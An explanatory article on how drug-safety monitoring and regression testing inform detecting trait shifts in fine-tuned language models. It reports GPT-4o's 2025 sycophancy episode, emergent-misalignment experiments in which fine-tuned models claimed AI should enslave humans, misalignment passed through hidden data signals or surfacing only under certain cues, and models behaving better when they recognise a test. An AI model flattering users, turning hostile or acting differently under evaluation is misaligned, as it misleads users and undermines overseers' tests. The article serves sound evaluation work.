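# What Drug Safety Monitoring and Software Regression Testing Teach About Detecting Unexpected Trait Changes in Fine-Tuned Models

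## Why can a fine-tuned model change in ways its tests do not show?

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on new data, usually to make it better at a particular job. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict text from a very large collection of it. Developers then fine-tune them in one of two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A hospital or a law firm may later fine-tune the same model again for its own work. All of this training changes the same network that produces the model's other answers, so a change made for one purpose can alter unrelated behaviour.

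A trait is a stable tendency that a model shows across many prompts, such as flattery or honesty. A trait shift is a change in how often or how strongly the model shows a trait, compared with before fine-tuning. Developers can check for trait shifts before release with a trait panel, which is a fixed list of traits, each with its own prompts and scoring rule.

A panel item for flattery might use this invented prompt: "I'm putting my savings into a shop that sells only left-hand gloves. Brilliant, isn't it?" A second language model, called the judge, scores each answer on a scale from 0 for a frank assessment to 100 for unreserved praise. Suppose the original model scores 15 on this item and the fine-tune scores 70. A difference on one prompt is weak evidence, so a panel has many prompts for each trait, and testers compare the models' average scores.

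Real panels look much like this. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, used 24 traits with at least 100 test questions each and a judge's score from 0 to 100. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, assembled 3,202 items for eight kinds of bad behaviour, among them deception, discrimination and sycophancy (the research term for flattering people or agreeing with them too readily). They count the share of answers that show a behaviour and express the shift as a fraction of the room left for it to grow:

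shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a behaviour rises from 10% of answers to 28% (invented figures), the shift is 0.18 / 0.90, or 0.20. Hunter and colleagues' panel includes spitefulness and narcissism, which are not among Domingues and colleagues' eight behaviours. Domingues and colleagues say that their eight do not cover every form of misbehaviour.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

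In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's post-mortem and the fullest account of the episode, reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI recognised this behaviour as a safety concern for users in poor mental health.

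The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory from earlier chats and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal to reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also judged that user feedback tends to favour agreeable answers.

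OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the scores generally looked good. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm by malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Neither set measured flattery. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give the new model to a small number of users and compare their reactions with those of other users. Those who got the new model seemed to like it, but the measures included thumbs-up clicks, the same kind of signal that the update had added to the training reward. A model trained to win approval will tend to score well on a measure of approval, so the A/B tests were a weak check for flattery.

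Experienced staff also talk with each new model, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some of them said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. The release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, discourage it and its researchers were already studying related matters such as emotional reliance. Managers therefore had to weigh a few people's unease against favourable numbers, and they chose to launch.

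The Decoder, relaying reporting by the New York Times, gives a harsher account. It says the team responsible for the model's tone found the candidate too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management went ahead because users of that version came back more often. If so, staff had identified the sycophancy before release, and the failure was more in the decision than in detection. The two accounts conflict and neither is conclusive, but in both, nobody had a sycophancy score to compare with the other scores. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that reviewers had hundreds of signals, and argues that having so many makes it easy to believe they cover everything. He thinks OpenAI had made its training more complicated faster than it had extended its evaluations.

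The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and ended the next day. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) recounts that by the weekend users were complaining about effusive and misplaced praise. It had taken them about two days to find a problem that had passed the whole release review. The chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to late on April 29. That explanation blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. OpenAI published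 a detailed post-mortem on May 2.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to block launches over hallucination (the confident statement of falsehoods), deception, unreliability or personality faults, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also planned to add an early-testing phase for volunteers, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates. The company has since retired GPT-4o, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 cut sycophantic answers by more than two thirds. These measures address sycophancy, but OpenAI concedes in its post-mortem that evaluations will not catch everything, and the next unwanted trait may again be one without a test.

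### Emergent misalignment

Sycophancy has a visible link to the training that caused it, because the reward favoured approval. Other trait shifts have no visible link to the training data. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model harmful or hostile on unrelated subjects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) review and extend an experiment they first published in 2025.

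Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each, a user asks for help with code, and the answer is only code with a security hole, without comment or warning. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks. The researchers also asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They sampled answers, filtered out incoherent text, and had GPT-4o score the rest from 0 to 100 for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology or gave plainly illegal advice. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%.

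Three sets of control models help narrow down the cause. The first was trained on secure code in the same format, and the second was trained to comply with harmful requests. The third was trained on the same insecure code, but with a user who explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. None showed similar misalignment. Because the insecure code did not have the same effect when the user had a legitimate reason to request it, Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers as well as their content.

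The altered trait can be even less related to the training data. In a later experiment, the same researchers had GPT-4o continue number sequences under an instruction to be evil, deleted the instruction, and fine-tuned a model on the numbers alone. The resulting model was again misaligned, though the data contained telling numbers such as 666. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a stricter test, in which a misaligned GPT-4.1 generated the sequences and researchers removed every completion containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations. Training on the remaining data could still pass on misalignment. Someone reading such a dataset would have no reason to add a test for hostility towards humans.

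The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Betley and colleagues found it nearly absent in weaker models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces it but reports that it is brittle and may partly reflect quirks of the datasets and scoring. Schreiber and Goldstein, cited in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), attempted a replication and found misalignment that held up across repeated training runs in only 2 of 12 openly available models. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on the same 13 datasets, and the average shift ranged from 0.565 in one model to 0.001 in another, with no clear relation to model size. The 20% figure therefore applies to GPT-4o and that dataset and is not a general rate. This variation makes fine-tuned models harder to test, because a reassuring result on one model is weak evidence about another.

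Milder training also moves traits that nobody targeted. Hunter and colleagues trained models to increase one trait at a time and measured all the others, which moved on average about a quarter as much as the target. Some of the links were odd. Supervised fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests, and fine-tuning for duty-based ethics raised self-preservation. They then forecast these side effects and scored each forecast by rank correlation, where 1 means exactly the right order and 0 means no relation. The best forecast for supervised fine-tuning, which came from running the same training on other models, scored 0.71. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model given the trait definitions but not the results, scored about 0.35. Informed guesswork, which is how people mostly draw up panels, therefore has some value, but not much.

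For reinforcement learning, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) offers a mechanism based on the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's average to how the trait varies with reproductive success. If reward replaces reproductive success in the equation, any trait that happens to accompany high-scoring answers will spread, even when the reward correctly describes the task. The paper compares this with the foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred only for tameness, which also developed floppy ears and spotted coats.

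### Three ways a panel fails

The simplest reason is that the tests do not measure the trait that changed. GPT-4o's sycophancy is the standard example, and Domingues and colleagues measured another. Averaged over their eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. Those questions do not specifically test for discrimination, which shifted by 0.18 on Domingues and colleagues' own panel. Across 104 fine-tunes, rates on the eight questions closely followed the overall size of the change, but they were much worse at showing which behaviour had changed. Among pairs of fine-tunes with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A longer list of tests helps, but Domingues and colleagues could find the shift in discrimination only because they had thought to test for it.

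Tests may also cover a trait but use prompts that fail to bring it out. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers to their eight questions as Python code, a format closer to the training data, the misalignment rate rose in every model trained on insecure code, including models that had shown no misalignment under the plain wording. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern after three common remedies: mixing harmless examples into the data, fine-tuning afterwards on good behaviour, and inoculation prompting, where the training prompts openly ask for the bad behaviour so that the model does not learn it as a default. All three lowered the overall rate, but the treated models could look fine on standard questions and still misbehave broadly when a prompt contained certain cues, which are hard to predict. A developer who relies on the panel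 to confirm that a remedy worked may therefore pass a model that still has the fault.

Finally, the change may be too small or too rare for the tests to detect. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses 72 open-ended questions. One bad answer in 72 is 1.4%, which the paper treats as the noise floor, the level that an unaltered model could reach by chance. It sets the alarm at 6%, so if the judge can score all 72 answers, it takes five bad ones to trigger the alarm. A fine-tune that misbehaves 3% of the time would give about two bad answers on average and would usually pass. A lower threshold would cause more false alarms. But a rate too low to detect in 72 answers can still harm many people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update. If each had one conversation a week and one conversation in 10,000 went badly wrong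 (an invented rate), 50,000 people would be affected every week.

These failures need different fixes. Using more prompts per trait will expose a rare behaviour, but it won't detect a change in a trait that nobody listed. Testing more traits won't help find a behaviour that appears only when the user asks for Python code.

### Thalidomide and the broken update

Medicine faced these problems earlier with thalidomide, which the German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling as a sedative in the late 1950s and doctors also prescribed for morning sickness. According to *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil*, animal tests had shown sedation, no unwanted effects the day after a dose and no relevant death rate even at high doses, and the company's leaflets recommended the drug for pregnant women. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*,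 reports that the drug reached 46 countries, was advertised as completely safe and caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children. In 1961 two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia, independently identified the drug as the cause. McBride had noticed malformations in up to 20% of babies whose mothers took it, compared with the usual 1.5%, according to *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*. Supply ended in Britain in November 1961 and in most other countries by 1962.

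Exactly which tests Grünenthal ran is still disputed, but a test for sedation and lethality cannot reveal harm to an embryo, just as a coding test cannot reveal flattery. Even a test for birth defects might have missed the harm if it used mice, the usual test animals, which Vargesson notes are less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits or monkeys. Testing before approval became stricter after the disaster, but *Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting of Congenital Malformations* points out that a drug that causes a rare malformation in only some pregnancies can still get through. Regulators therefore also organised the collection of spontaneous reports, which are voluntary reports by patients, clinicians or companies of suspected side effects, so that they could keep looking for harm once a drug was on sale.

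Software developers face a more ordinary version of this problem. A change to how an online shop rounds sales tax might work as intended but break refunds that relied on the old figures. Programmers call this a regression, and after every change they rerun regression tests to check that earlier behaviour still holds. They build up these tests largely by adding one after each failure, much as OpenAI did with sycophancy.

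Neither drug safety monitoring nor software regression testing treats a pass as proof that nothing else has changed. A certificate for a fine-tuned model would have to go further and state, based on a panel of tests, that no trait has shifted by more than a given amount, including traits the panel does not test and behaviour its prompts do not elicit. Whether any finite panel can support such a statement, or a weaker but still useful one, depends first on how much change a clean result rules out in the traits the panel does test.

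## What does a clean test result rule out?

Suppose a judge reads 300 replies from a fine-tuned model and finds no flattery. The model's rate of flattery is probably low, but it may not be zero. A model that flatters in one of every thousand replies, on average, would still produce 300 clean replies about three times in four. A short calculation shows which rates a clean result makes implausible.

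### The rule of three

Call the true rate p, the probability that a single reply shows the trait. The probability that a reply is clean is then 1 − p. If the replies are independent of one another, the probability that all n of them are clean is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as the rate rises. By convention, a rate stops being plausible when it would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest plausible rate therefore satisfies:

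(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line follows because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. If no events occur in n trials, the 95% upper bound on p is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 JAMA article, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues explained it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or even no complications in their series of keyhole operations, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). They give the rule for samples of more than 30 patients. For smaller samples, the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is safer.

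If a model gives 299 replies and none shows a trait, we can be 95% confident that the trait's rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean replies, and below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. The monitor for emergent misalignment uses only 72 questions, so even if every answer is clean, the rate could still be 4%. The monitor also allows four bad answers without raising an alarm. With four, the 95% upper bound is about 12%, so a model can pass with a true rate twice the 6% alarm level.

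The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean result would turn up less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% chance that the true rate is below the bound. On a panel with many traits, the chances of error add up. For 24 traits, the number that Hunter and colleagues used, a developer who wants at most a 5% chance of any mistaken bound can allow each trait an error chance of only 0.05/24. The 3 in the rule then becomes 6.2, and a 1% bound takes about 615 clean replies per trait, or nearly 15,000 in all.

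The bound is an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper bounds to be cautious can backfire in later calculations. A developer who added up 24 bounds of 1% would conclude that up to 24% of replies might be faulty, even if every true rate were close to zero. The paper recommends starting from what people already know about the event. If similar fine-tunes have often become sycophantic, 299 clean replies should leave more doubt than if none has.

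### Why drug trials miss rare harms

The same arithmetic applies to patients. Regulators and drug companies agree on common standards through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Its guideline *Population Exposure* (1995) covers drugs for long-term use against non-life-threatening conditions. ICH expects about 1,500 patients in total, of whom 300 to 600 take the drug for six months and 100 for at least a year.

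If none of 1,500 patients has a particular side effect, the rule of three puts its rate below 1 in 500. The bounds are looser for harms that take months to appear, at 0.5% to 1% from the six-month group and 3% (ICH's own figure) from the one-year group. ICH does not expect trials before approval to characterise harms rarer than 1 in 1,000. A harm at exactly that rate has a 22% chance of not appearing in any of 1,500 patients. Even when a case occurs, investigators have to distinguish it from illness that would have happened anyway, which is hard without a comparison group. ICH allows for larger trials when a specific harm is already suspected from animal studies or related drugs.

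Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, counted how many people had taken each of 498 new medicines before the European Union approved it between 2011 and 2023. The median was 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases, and 1,787 for the rest. If nobody in groups of those sizes had a particular side effect, the upper bound on its rate would be about 1 in 110 for the smaller group and 1 in 600 for the larger. Among 154 non-orphan medicines for chronic use, only 54% demonstrably met the guideline for how many people should take a medicine for six months before approval. Public documents lacked usable six-month figures for another 37%, so the true share may be higher.

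Some risks that trials miss are found after approval. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs and biologics that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 through 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, they counted 123 regulatory actions over newly identified risks: three withdrawals for safety reasons, 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and 59 FDA safety communications. These actions involved 71 of the products, or 32%. The median time from approval to a product's first action was 4.2 years.

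Events were about twice as frequent among products with accelerated approval and nearly four times as frequent among psychiatric ones. The study does not show how many of these harms were too rare for the trials to detect. Some may have appeared only after longer use or in different patients, and the count leaves out any risk on which the FDA took no such action. The rate also depends on what counts as an event. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%), but it includes new "warnings and precautions" on the label, which Downing and colleagues did not count. At most 12 of the 52 drugs had an action of a kind they did count.

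Generating a reply costs much less than testing a drug on a patient, so an AI developer can rule out lower rates of harm than a drug company can. But a popular model has far more users than most drugs, so its developer needs to rule out lower rates to limit harm to the same number of people.

### How far should a clean result change a belief?

A bound shows which rates are implausible, but a developer deciding whether to release a model may also want to know how much safer a clean result makes the model look. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is risky divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. The further the ratio falls below 1, the stronger the evidence that the model is acceptable.

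Kaur's main example has 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Suppose that a risky model fails on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%. The risky model would pass all 520 prompts 59.4% of the time, and the acceptable one 77.1% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.77, so someone who initially thought the tested model was equally likely to be either one should, after a clean result, lower the chance that it is the risky one from 50% to 44%.

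The result depends heavily on how common the harm is. The table shows the same test at other rates, always comparing a risky model with one that fails half as often. The ratios and sample sizes come from Kaur's figures, and the probabilities follow from the ratios.

| Risky model's failure rate | Chance that it passes 520 prompts | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Probability of the risky model, starting from 50% | Clean replies needed for a ratio of 0.1 |
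|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 0.77 | 44% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 0.97 | 49% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 0.997 | 50% | 460,514 |

A clean result is strong evidence against common harms but almost no evidence against rare ones. A model that fails on 1% of prompts should produce about five failures in 520, so a clean result would be unlikely, but a model that fails once in 100,000 prompts would almost always pass the same test.

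Kaur's "evidential ceiling" is the most that one result can shift the odds on a given testing budget. With 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can halve the odds of the risky model only if that model's failure rate is above about 1 in 70,000. For rarer harms, Kaur argues, developers should look for another kind of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks. The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. If releasing a bad model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two models seem equally likely beforehand, the odds of the risky model must fall to 0.01 before release. That takes 915 clean replies when the risky model's failure rate is 1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

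The paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and goes back to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The arithmetic is easy to check, but the failure rates and the choice to compare each rate with half of itself are assumptions. If the alternative to a 0.1% failure rate is a model that never fails, the ratio for the same 520 clean replies is 0.59 instead of 0.77, though the pattern in the table still holds.

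Kaur's comparison at a 1% failure rate needs care. The paper rates a clean result as 1.4 times as strong as a single observed failure, but both results favour the safer model, because even a model with a 0.5% failure rate would be expected to fail two or three times in 520. At 0.1%, a single failure instead favours the risky model, raising its probability from 50% to 61%.

### Making rare behaviour easier to find

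These sample sizes assume that testers find failures by chance. Skilled testers who adapt their prompts can learn more from each attempt. In an illustration by Kaur, a testing campaign has a 90% chance of drawing out harm from a risky model and a 10% chance with an acceptable one. A single campaign that finds nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, which is about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts provide at the 0.1% rate. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is only 0.67. Testers therefore need to know both success rates, and they can measure the rate for risky models by trying the campaign on a model known to be harmful. Even a campaign of a hundred prompts counts as one trial, because each prompt depends on the replies before it.

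Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it shows the unwanted behaviour more often, then collect its replies. They weight each bad reply by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the altered one. A bad reply that the original was a thousand times less likely to write counts as a thousandth of a failure. The average weight across all the collected replies, with the other replies counted as zero, estimates the original model's failure rate.

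On small open models, this method matched estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and it could estimate rates around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. The researchers tested it for harmful answers, sycophancy and hallucination. It requires access to the model's internal weights, and it can underestimate a behaviour that takes a form the altered model rarely produces. Testers must also choose in advance which behaviour to make more frequent, so the method reduces the number of replies needed to measure a listed trait but does not identify new traits to list.

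### Near-duplicate prompts

The rule of three treats each reply as a fresh trial. Test writers, however, often produce prompts by varying a few templates, and replies to near-identical prompts tend to succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of prompts in each family, and ρ is the correlation between replies within a family, from 0 for none to 1 for identical results. In an invented example, a panel has 300 prompts in 12 families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1. The divisor is 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 88 and the bound rises from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur cautions that using an effective sample size in the formula is only an approximation, and recommends a model that represents the correlation directly.

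Sampling several replies to each prompt raises a similar problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the model card reports failures by prompt, so readers cannot work out the failure rate per reply, which is closer to what users experience.

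A few replies also provide little evidence about any single prompt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports no failures in three tries for 81.7% of prompt-model pairs, with a small number of pairs accounting for most failures. By the exact formula, three clean replies rule out only failure rates above 63% for that prompt. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once with its most probable wording. When it answered each 10,000 times, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer, though a single harmful reply was enough to count a request. With a limited budget, sampling one reply to each of many prompts is usually better for estimating an average rate across users, while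 sampling the same prompts repeatedly shows which ones are dangerous.

### Mistakes by the judge

The bound applies to the rate that the judge measures, which differs from the true rate if the judge makes mistakes. If the judge catches a share s of real cases and wrongly flags a share f of clean replies, then:

measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose a judge catches 60% of flattering replies and never raises a false alarm. After 299 clean results, the measured rate is below 1%, but the true rate could be as high as 1.7%. If the judge instead wrongly flags 1% of clean replies, a model that never flatters has only a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts unflagged. People can remove false alarms by rereading the flagged replies, but to find missed cases they would also have to read replies that the judge passed. A larger panel does not help if the judge always misses the same kind of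 flattery.

When a medical study reports no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients it followed, for how long, and how thorough its detection methods were. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives the example of a study whose doctors apply the criteria for liver damage inconsistently. Even if their random errors are equally common among patients who take the drug and those who do not, the errors tend to hide a real difference between the groups. Using the same judge on a model before and after fine-tuning therefore does not cancel the judge's mistakes. Comparing the two versions also requires larger samples than bounding one model's rate.

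### Prompts that differ from real use

Even with independent replies and a perfect judge, the bound holds only for prompts like those in the test. Kaur illustrates this with a model that misbehaves on only one kind of request, which almost never appears in the test but makes up nearly all of the model's real use. The test will be clean, but the model will fail almost everyone. Without some reason to think that test prompts resemble real ones, a clean result sets no limit on the failure rate in use. The test can also understate that rate if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

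Small differences in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model under test. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million. When the paraphrase asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", the estimate was 28%. This was the worst of the 25 paraphrases, so it does not show how much rewording usually changes the rate. Angell and colleagues could still predict the worst rates among unseen requests from a sample of the others. But they had divided one collection at random, so the unseen requests came from the same source as the sample. This does not show that a developer could predict failures on requests of a different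 kind.

Picato, a gel for a skin condition called actinic keratosis, shows the same problem in medicine. Bouwman and colleagues report that 1,165 patients used it in trials before its approval in 2012, each for at most three days. If none of them had a particular immediate side effect, that would bound its rate at about 1 in 390. The gel left the European market in 2020 after evidence linked it to a higher rate of skin cancer, which three days of exposure could not have revealed. Similarly, a panel of single questions does not bound how a model behaves late in a long conversation.

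### The bound covers only what the judge scored

Drug trials have one advantage over trait panels because investigators record unwanted events whether or not anyone predicted them. A trial with 1,500 patients therefore gives some bound on how common any harm is, provided a patient or doctor would notice and report it. A panel's judge scores only what its rule describes. If 300 replies to users' business plans contained no flattery but often expressed contempt for the users' families, the flattery score would still be clean.

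A developer who keeps the replies can score them again when somebody thinks of another trait, though prompts meant to bring out flattery may not bring out the new one. The rule of three cannot estimate how much behaviour nobody has thought to score. Before the April 2025 update, GPT-4o could have given 30,000 faultless answers about suicide and health, and those scores would not have ruled out any rate of flattery from zero to 100%.

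## How does drug safety turn voluntary reports into warnings?

Once a drug is on sale, regulators depend heavily on spontaneous reports, which reach them only if somebody suspects harm and chooses to report it. Specialists in drug safety, or pharmacovigilance, have to find new side effects among millions of these reports without knowing which effects to look for. They count how often each event is reported with each drug, pick out the combinations reported more often than expected, and read the reports behind them.

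### From the patient to the database

Suppose a 68-year-old woman starts taking a new blood-pressure drug, drug X, and turns yellow three weeks later. Her doctor suspects the drug and stops it. In the European Union, anyone can report a suspected side effect to the national medicines authority or to the company that sells the drug (Bahri, 2025, *Pharmacovigilance*). Every report then goes to EudraVigilance, a database that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs.

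The American equivalent is the FDA's Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which most published research calls by its old name, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). AEMS launched on 11 March 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems*, and it also replaces separate systems for vaccines and for animal drugs and foods, according to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026), which still uses the old name, puts the number of reports the system received in 2025 at more than two million.

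A report combines coded fields with a free-text account. The fields cover the patient's age and sex, each drug with its dose, dates and purpose, the events, the outcome and the kind of person reporting. A code marks each drug as the primary suspect, a secondary suspect or merely taken at the same time. Because a report can list several drugs and events, it can contain many drug-event pairs. Lopez and colleagues drew 1,562 pairs from 215 reports, or about seven per report.

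Doctors might describe the same symptom as "went yellow", "jaundiced" or "icteric". To count these reports together, coders translate the words into the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), a standard vocabulary arranged in levels. All three descriptions could become the Preferred Term "jaundice", which belongs to broader groups and finally to an organ system. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) recommends Preferred Terms, the second-finest level, for routine screening because they do well at both catching real side effects and limiting false alarms.

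Coding can also separate reports that belong together. If two reports are coded as "acute kidney injury" and two as "subacute kidney injury", neither term reaches the usual minimum of three reports, even though all four patients had much the same problem. Under EMA's test, analysts can treat two terms as synonyms if someone reporting a single patient, without a specialist's opinion, couldn't reasonably tell which term to use.

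The codes show that drug X and jaundice appear on the same form. The narrative may be the only place that mentions that the woman had gallstones, or that her skin began to yellow before she took the first tablet. Narratives contain medical history, the order of events and diagnostic test results, according to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024). They can also identify patients, so the FDA does not publish them with the coded data, and outside researchers may have to request them under freedom-of-information law.

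Before counting cases, staff have to deal with repeated reports of the same one. The woman and her doctor might both report her jaundice, and the company might send an update a month later. EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) records 1,765,581 post-approval reports in one year, covering about 1.13 million individual cases. EMA also assessed 202,820 pairs of possible duplicates.

### Counting every pair

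Twenty reports of jaundice with drug X mean little without knowing how often jaundice appears in reports about other drugs. Suppose that the database holds 100,000 reports, of which 1,000 concern drug X. Software sorts them into a two-by-two table (all figures are invented):

| | Jaundice | Any other event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 100 | d = 98,900 | 99,000 |
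| Total | 120 | 99,880 | 100,000 |

Jaundice appears in 2% of the reports about drug X and in about 0.1% of the others. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the first share by the second:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 0.02 / 0.00101 = 19.8

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) does the same with odds, the number of reports with jaundice divided by the number without it:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = 0.02041 / 0.00101 = 20.2

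The two results are close because jaundice is rare in both rows. The information component (IC) instead compares the observed number of reports with the number that would be expected if drug X and jaundice had nothing to do with each other:

expected = (a + b) × (a + c) / (a + b + c + d) = 1,000 × 120 / 100,000 = 1.2

IC = log2(observed / expected) = log2(20 / 1.2) = 4.06

An IC of 0 means that the database has as many reports as expected, and each additional point doubles the ratio of actual to expected reports. Here the database has 16.7 times as many reports as expected. This ratio is lower than the PRR because the calculation of the expected number includes drug X's own reports of jaundice.

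All three measures detect disproportionality, meaning that people report an event with one drug more often than the rest of the database would predict. Reports about other drugs stand in for the background rate of jaundice among people who take medicines. This assumes, as EMA's addendum states, that those reports involve a wide mixture of drugs, most of which do not cause the event.

Analysts then apply a rule to decide which pairs to examine more closely. The table lists the most common rules, according to Cutroneo and colleagues. EBGM comes from a fourth method, the gamma-Poisson shrinker, which needs data from the whole database, not just one table.

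| Measure | Result for drug X | Usual rule for flagging a pair |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | 19.8 | At least 3 reports, and a lower 95% confidence limit above 1. Alternatively, at least 3 reports, a PRR of 2 or more and a chi-square of 4 or more |
| ROR | 20.2 | At least 3 reports, and a lower 95% confidence limit above 1 |
| IC | 4.06 | Lower 95% limit (IC025) above 0 |
| EBGM | Depends on the other pairs | Lower limit (EB05) of 2 or more |

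Chi-square measures how far the counts depart from what would be expected if drug and event were unrelated. For drug X it is about 282, far above 4. The confidence limits for the ROR come from a short formula:

95% limits = exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

For drug X they are 12.4 and 32.8, so the pair easily qualifies.

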